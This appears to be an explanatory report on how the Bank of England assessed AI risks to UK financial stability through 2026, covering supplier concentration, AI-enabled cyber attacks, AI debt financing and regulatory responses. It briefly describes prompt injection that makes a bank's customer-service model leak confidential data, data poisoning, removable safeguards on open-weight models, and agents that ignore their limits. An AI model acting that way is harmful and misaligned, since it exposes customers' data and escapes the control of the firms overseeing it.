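The most advanced models are so expensive to build that Breeden expected a few companies to dominate the market. If many banks used the same company's model to serve customers and the model stopped working, the banks might all be unable to make urgent payments, such as those needed to complete a house purchase.

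Something similar happened in July 2024, when the cyber security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that caused IT failures worldwide, including temporary outages at important banking and payment services. The financial system survived, and most short outages are probably harmless. The danger is greater if a failure lasts for days and firms cannot switch quickly to another supplier. Breeden also said that a fault at a supplier of data or computing power might cause models to perform badly instead of stopping. This could be worse, because a bank may not notice.

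Freely available models could make firms less dependent on a few developers. But if hundreds of firms adapt the same free model, they may all inherit the same flaw, which could cause the shared lending errors described above even if the firms have no supplier in common.

### Cyber attacks

Criminals can use AI to imitate a manager's voice or face and persuade an employee to send money. They can also corrupt the data a bank's model learns from (data poisoning), or write instructions that make a customer-service model reveal confidential information (prompt injection). If many banks use a model with the same weakness, an attack that works on one may work on all. The damage from a single attack can also spread if other firms depend on the victim, or if customers lose confidence and withdraw their money.

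Banks can also use AI to detect intruders and malicious software. In 2025 the FPC therefore expected a technological arms race and considered the overall effect on stability uncertain. By July 2026 it was more worried, and judged in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that rapid progress in frontier AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability. The models were increasingly able to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale and over several stages of an attack.

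The July report also covered a risk created by defending against attacks. As AI finds flaws faster, banks must repair their software more quickly and more often. A hurried repair can break something, so services may fail more often even if no attacker gets in.

By November the FPC was also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank said these models could be cheaper to run than proprietary ones and their safeguards could be easier to remove. That would weaken developers' control over who uses the most capable models, as Bailey had expected in July.

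### The boom in AI shares and debt

The 2025 paper covered how financial firms and criminals use AI, but not what would happen if the companies that build AI lost much of their value. A bank that used no AI could still suffer from such a fall, because it might have lent to those companies or to funds that owned their shares. The paper did mention that AI could ruin other businesses and leave them unable to repay their loans, but it was not meant to cover every risk.

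In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the FPC said that US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble of around 2000. Industry estimates put spending on AI infrastructure at more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from external finance, mostly debt.

Share prices had risen further by July 2026, especially for AI companies, partly because companies had reported good profits. But the forecasts behind the prices depended on companies building their data centres on schedule, continuing to find finance, and selling AI across the economy. Hedge funds had also borrowed much more to invest in shares. If AI profits were lower than expected, these funds could face the same problem as the bond funds in the illustration.

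The July report also connected AI to government debt. Investors were counting on AI to raise economic growth, which would make it easier for governments to repay their debts. If investors stopped expecting this growth, they might demand higher interest from governments just as share prices were falling. Heavily indebted governments would then have less room to support the economy.

#### The November 2026 figures

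In November the Bank estimated that AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers, the largest technology and cloud companies, would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. This is a narrower measure than the $450 billion of AI-related debt the Bank cited in the autumn. According to Morningstar, the industry was issuing more bonds than the UK government when chipmakers and data-centre operators were included. The Bank expected AI companies to need even more finance in 2027.

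It estimated the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. These commitments are hard for investors to assess. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data centre while a technology company guarantees the loan or promises to rent the data centre for many years. The technology company may have to pay if the project fails, even though the debt does not appear on its balance sheet.

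In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies then look healthier than they would if they had to find outside customers and investors, and problems at one quickly spread to the other.

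The FPC had also become more concerned about the effect on other borrowers. In July it had seen little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for governments and other businesses to raise money. In November it thought that AI companies' demand for capital might be helping to push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world. If so, households and businesses may already be paying more interest on their own loans because of AI investment.

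In the week before the November report, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices later partly recovered. Some hedge funds amplified the price swings by cutting their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited. This is reasonably good evidence that the financial system can cope with a sharp fall in AI shares. It is weaker evidence that the system can cope with a fall that lasts for months, when companies would have to keep repaying debt with less revenue than they had expected. The FPC warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might sell government bonds too.

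### Cyber risk and control of agents in the November report

The wording of the FPC's November report suggests an order of risks, although the FPC did not number them. The report gave cyber and operational risks their own heading in the summary, said that they had "risen significantly", and described them as a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank will also include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

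The summary covered the control of agents mainly as a reason why these risks were growing. The FPC said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and when several interact. Aligning an agent means making it pursue the aims people intended. An agent that ignores its limits can cause an operational failure without any attacker, and criminals can use capable agents to carry out attacks.

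The FPC also considered how agents could amplify volatility and put pressure on liquidity in markets and payments, Business Quarter reported. For example, agents that manage households' savings might all react to the same bad news by moving money out of one bank within minutes. Even a sound bank might be unable to find enough cash in time. The FPC expected the risk from agents to grow as firms gave them more to do, whereas it considered the cyber threat serious already.

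## Are the existing rules enough, and what has the Bank done?

For years the Bank held that it needed no special rules for AI, because its general rules already covered what firms did with it. Under this approach, called technology-agnostic regulation, a firm has to control its risks whether it uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk. The Bank still regulates this way, but during 2026 it became much less confident that its general rules were enough.

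### The rules the Bank relied on

If a bank buys an AI model to approve loans and runs it on Amazon's cloud, four sets of requirements apply, none of them specific to AI.

In May 2023, the PRA published model risk management principles for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It expects these banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by how much harm they could do, have people who did not build a model check it, and monitor how each model performs. The PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to the Bank of England's reply to the Treasury Committee. But the principles are supervisory expectations, not strict rules, and they do not cover insurers or many smaller banks.

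The rules on senior managers make a named executive answerable for each important part of the business. If the loan model goes badly wrong, the executive responsible cannot use the model as an excuse. Regulators can ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent the failure, and can punish them if they did not.

Under the operational resilience rules, a bank must identify its most important services, such as payments, and decide how long each could be out of action before the harm became intolerable. It must then show that it could restore each one within its limit in a severe but plausible scenario.

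All of these requirements fall on the bank, even when Amazon is at fault. Parliament tried to close this gap in 2023 with the critical third parties regime. The Bank, PRA and FCA may set rules for a designated supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one.

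### What firms told the Bank in 2022

In October 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper, DP5/22, to set out how existing rules applied to AI and ask whether they should change. A year later they published FS2/23, which summarised the replies and made no policy proposals. Many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, but they wanted better coordination between regulators and guidance that regulators could update as the technology changed. They were also concerned about the growing use of other companies' models and data.

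The Bank has cited this feedback in defence of its approach ever since, but it is weaker support than it looks. Firms said the rules did not get in their way, which does not show whether the rules would prevent a crisis, and firms are not the best judges of that. Their concern about outside models was more informative, and the 2026 AI Survey confirmed it.

There is still a good argument for general rules. An AI rulebook written in October 2022 would have been about models that score loans or detect fraud. ChatGPT came out the following month, and agents followed within a few years. A general duty on firms to understand and control their systems applies to all of these without amendment.

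### "Wait and see"

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The MPs wrote that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see approach" and "not doing enough", as reported by Sagar (2026) in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*.

The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and the FPC to use its power of recommendation if the Treasury was slow. It wanted the FCA to issue guidance by the same deadline on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand their AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services,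 Lawmakers Say* (2026). The last point is difficult to settle with general rules, because an executive who must take "reasonable steps" needs to know whether these include understanding a model that even its developers can't fully explain.

Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April. She rejected the "wait and see" label and listed what the Bank had done. Besides DP5/22 and the model risk principles, the PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and held roundtables with banks and insurers. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group the Bank co-chairs, had published a template for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms. It had also published two scenarios of AI-assisted cyber attacks that firms could test themselves against.

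Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one dedicated to AI. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and simulating how AI agents trade. She confirmed that the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties. Officials were still gathering evidence, and the FPC would "continue to monitor" progress. She did not say whether the FPC would use its power to make recommendations.

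Both sides had a point. The Bank had clearly been active, and Breeden reported evidence that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system. But nearly everything on her list was research, discussion or voluntary guidance. She also said that the industry had welcomed the PRA's approach, but firms could be expected to welcome an approach that spared them new rules. She gave no timetable for turning the Bank's research into requirements, which matters because she wrote in the same letter that the risks could grow rapidly.

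### The first critical third parties

The Treasury made its first designations in July, and since 13 July the regulators have jointly overseen parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU had already designated 19 providers under its equivalent law by July, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

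Regulators can now require these suppliers to test how they would cope with failures, assess their own resilience, report incidents in stages and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their dependence on the suppliers.

The cloud providers the committee wanted were therefore included before its deadline, but only some of the AI providers it had in mind were. The nine include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models through their clouds, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

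The regime is also narrower than the FPC's concerns about AI. The regulators stated in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK finance. This suits a cloud outage well, but it is much less useful if a supplier's model keeps running and gives many banks the same bad advice. For example, many institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin software to manage investments. The regulators can ask whether Aladdin would survive a cyber attack, but the regime does not obviously let them ask whether it leads its users to sell the same assets at once.

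### What Mythos changed

The committee published Breeden's reply on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The reply was already out of date in one respect, because Bailey had warned two days earlier about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models could carry out attacks in several stages with little human help, whereas the best models two years earlier could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a problem that took a human expert about 12 hours. The problem involved working out how a piece of software functioned without its original code. The newest models also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks,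 which no earlier model had done. No one was defending these networks, so Bailey's caution about real-world targets still applied.

The effect on defenders was easier to see. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. The Bank of England's July Financial Stability Report noted that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about twenty times its usual number. Banks run a lot of software written by others, and each fix has to reach them before criminals work out which flaw it repairs.

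The cyber threat was already growing before these models arrived. Liz Oakes, an external member of the FPC, noted in a speech in May that the National Cyber Security Centre counted more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

#### The May joint statement

That month the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They wrote that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They said boards should understand the threat and pay to replace systems that vendors no longer support. Firms should find and fix flaws faster, using automation where appropriate. They should also know which outside software they depend on, restrict access to their networks, be able to recover quickly, and consider using AI in their own defences.

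The regulators added that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. They still thought the existing rules were right, but the new threat meant that firms had to follow them faster. This was sensible as an emergency measure, since new rules take many months to write and the most useful precautions were well known.

The existing rules work less well for failures that no single firm can prevent. In July the FPC set out three scenarios for the next few years. In the best, defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers, though they must repair software constantly and come to depend on a few AI companies. In the worst, attackers get powerful models quickly and the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply. In the middle scenario, the large banks adapt, but an attack on a small shared supplier, or on telecoms or energy, still disrupts many of them. Large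 banks could then be unable to make payments even if they all satisfied their supervisors.

### Breeden's speech at Sintra

On 30 June, Breeden told central bankers at Sintra that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and that progress now seemed faster still. She told them, "We were surprised this Spring," and said they should expect more surprises.

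Breeden said of technology-agnostic regulation that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". In April she had written only that the Bank was keeping its approach under review. She no longer assumed that the existing rules would cover future developments, though she did not say they had failed or announce new ones.

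The existing rules may not be enough when AI agents make payments. If you ask an agent to book a holiday and it pays for the wrong week, it is unclear whether you authorised the payment. Existing practice assumes that a person approved a particular sum for a particular recipient. An agent may make a dozen purchases from one vague instruction, and someone has to bear the loss when it misunderstands. The FPC noted in July that payment systems also need the same instruction to produce the same result every time, which AI systems do not guarantee. The Treasury plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt.

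In trading, Breeden thought regulators had to ask both whether each firm used its models well and whether anyone could observe and contain the models' combined behaviour. No senior manager at a single firm can be accountable for that combined behaviour.

### The options she raised

Breeden raised several possible remedies, mostly as questions, and did not discuss their drawbacks. These are considerable, though not always decisive.

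#### One bank standing in for another

Deposit insurance protects customers' money up to a limit if their bank fails financially, but nothing comparable helps customers of a solvent bank whose computers have stopped working. Breeden asked whether another bank should be able to take over the affected bank's basic functions, and cited "Power Banking", a programme Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep banking services available during wartime power cuts.

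The stand-in bank would need to know each customer's balance, so somebody would have to keep an up-to-date copy of the records outside the failed bank, where it would be another target for thieves. If attackers had altered the records before anyone noticed, the copy might be wrong too. The stand-in would also need cash. If ten million customers each withdrew £200, it would have to find £2 billion for a competitor that could not yet repay it. And if both banks used the same vulnerable software, the stand-in might be offline as well.

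This option is probably most useful in a limited form, such as small withdrawals and essential payments for a few days. The FPC raised this version in July, when it asked whether some critical services needed a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service.

#### Separate back-up systems

Breeden also asked whether key firms should have completely separate systems to switch to in an emergency, or be able to rebuild their main ones from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines from copies known to be clean.

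A back-up that runs the same software has the same flaws, so an attacker who can break one can usually break both. A back-up that runs different software avoids this, but a bank must then build, staff and repair two different systems. It must also keep their records identical without letting corrupted data pass between them.

Rebuilding is cheaper but slower. The affected bank has to work out when the intruder got in, restore records from before that date and reconstruct every transaction since. For a large bank this could take days, but customers may need their money within hours. Either requirement would burden smaller firms most, and the FPC has said that the cost of cyber resilience can already be a barrier to their growth. Applying the requirement only to the firms whose failure would do most damage, as Breeden suggested, would reduce this burden.

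#### Stopping the market

Breeden suggested studying market-wide safeguards for AI trading, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty models caused a meltdown. A pause gives people time to find the fault and buyers time to return.

A trading halt does not cancel debts, so the leveraged bond funds described earlier would still owe money. If their lenders demanded repayment during the halt, the funds would have to sell other assets, which could spread the trouble to a market that was working. Traders who see a halt coming may also rush to sell before it starts. A halt would also be hard to impose on British government bonds, because they trade largely between dealers and their clients and not on one exchange that an official could close. Stopping only the AI traders would be more precise, but it might make the fall worse if they included the main buyers. The AI Consortium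 had raised a similar concern about kill switches in payments.

Breeden mentioned that trading agents' goals could include public policy objectives. An agent might then accept a smaller profit to avoid destabilising the market. But a fund using such an agent would lose money to competitors that didn't, so this would probably need a common rule, which might not apply to foreign funds.

### Where things stood in December 2026

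By early December, the Bank had tightened its tests and begun to clarify its existing rules, but none of these options had become a requirement.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Senior managers' accountability, operational resilience | Rules in force |
| Model risk principles | Supervisory expectations in force for some banks |
| Critical third parties | Rules in force for nine suppliers |
| May joint statement | Published, with no new expectations |
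| Guidance on managing cyber risk | Proposal, open for comment until 26 February 2027 |
| Frontier AI in the cyber stress test | Planned for 2027 |
| Stand-in banks, separate back-ups, market-wide halts for AI trading | Ideas |

The proposed cyber guidance explains how existing requirements on governance, resilience and suppliers apply to cyber security, and Business Quarter reports that it adds no rules. Firms may find it useful, since respondents to DP5/22 had asked for practical guidance four years earlier. It leaves Breeden's question about agents unanswered. The regulators are consulting until 19 January on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

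The tests are more ambitious. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider. The Bank scheduled an exercise for December on how financial authorities would coordinate if several frontier AI incidents happened at once. In CBEST, testers try to break into a firm using the methods of real attackers, and the Bank is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do. The 2027 stress test will examine how firms and the wider sector would respond to disruption involving frontier AI and how they would restore their services.

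This partly meets the Treasury Committee's request. The MPs wanted to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI, whereas the 2027 exercise tests whether services can recover from disruption. The Bank has not announced a mandatory test for firms of a sell-off among trading agents, though it has simulations, scenario analysis and staff studies of agentic trading and payments.

The FPC's other decisions concerned bank capital. By early November it had kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%, while drawing attention to risks from AI, private credit and leverage, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Banks build up this extra capital in normal times and may use it in bad ones; at 2%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets in the UK holds £2 billion. On 26 November the committee kept its 13% benchmark for major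 banks' capital and went ahead with plans to lower some minimum requirements, although it warned that problems in energy, government debt and AI financing could happen at the same time, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

Capital helps banks withstand a collapse in AI shares and debt because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. It does little for a bank whose systems are down, so the FPC has turned towards recovery plans and oversight of suppliers to address its concern about cyber attacks.
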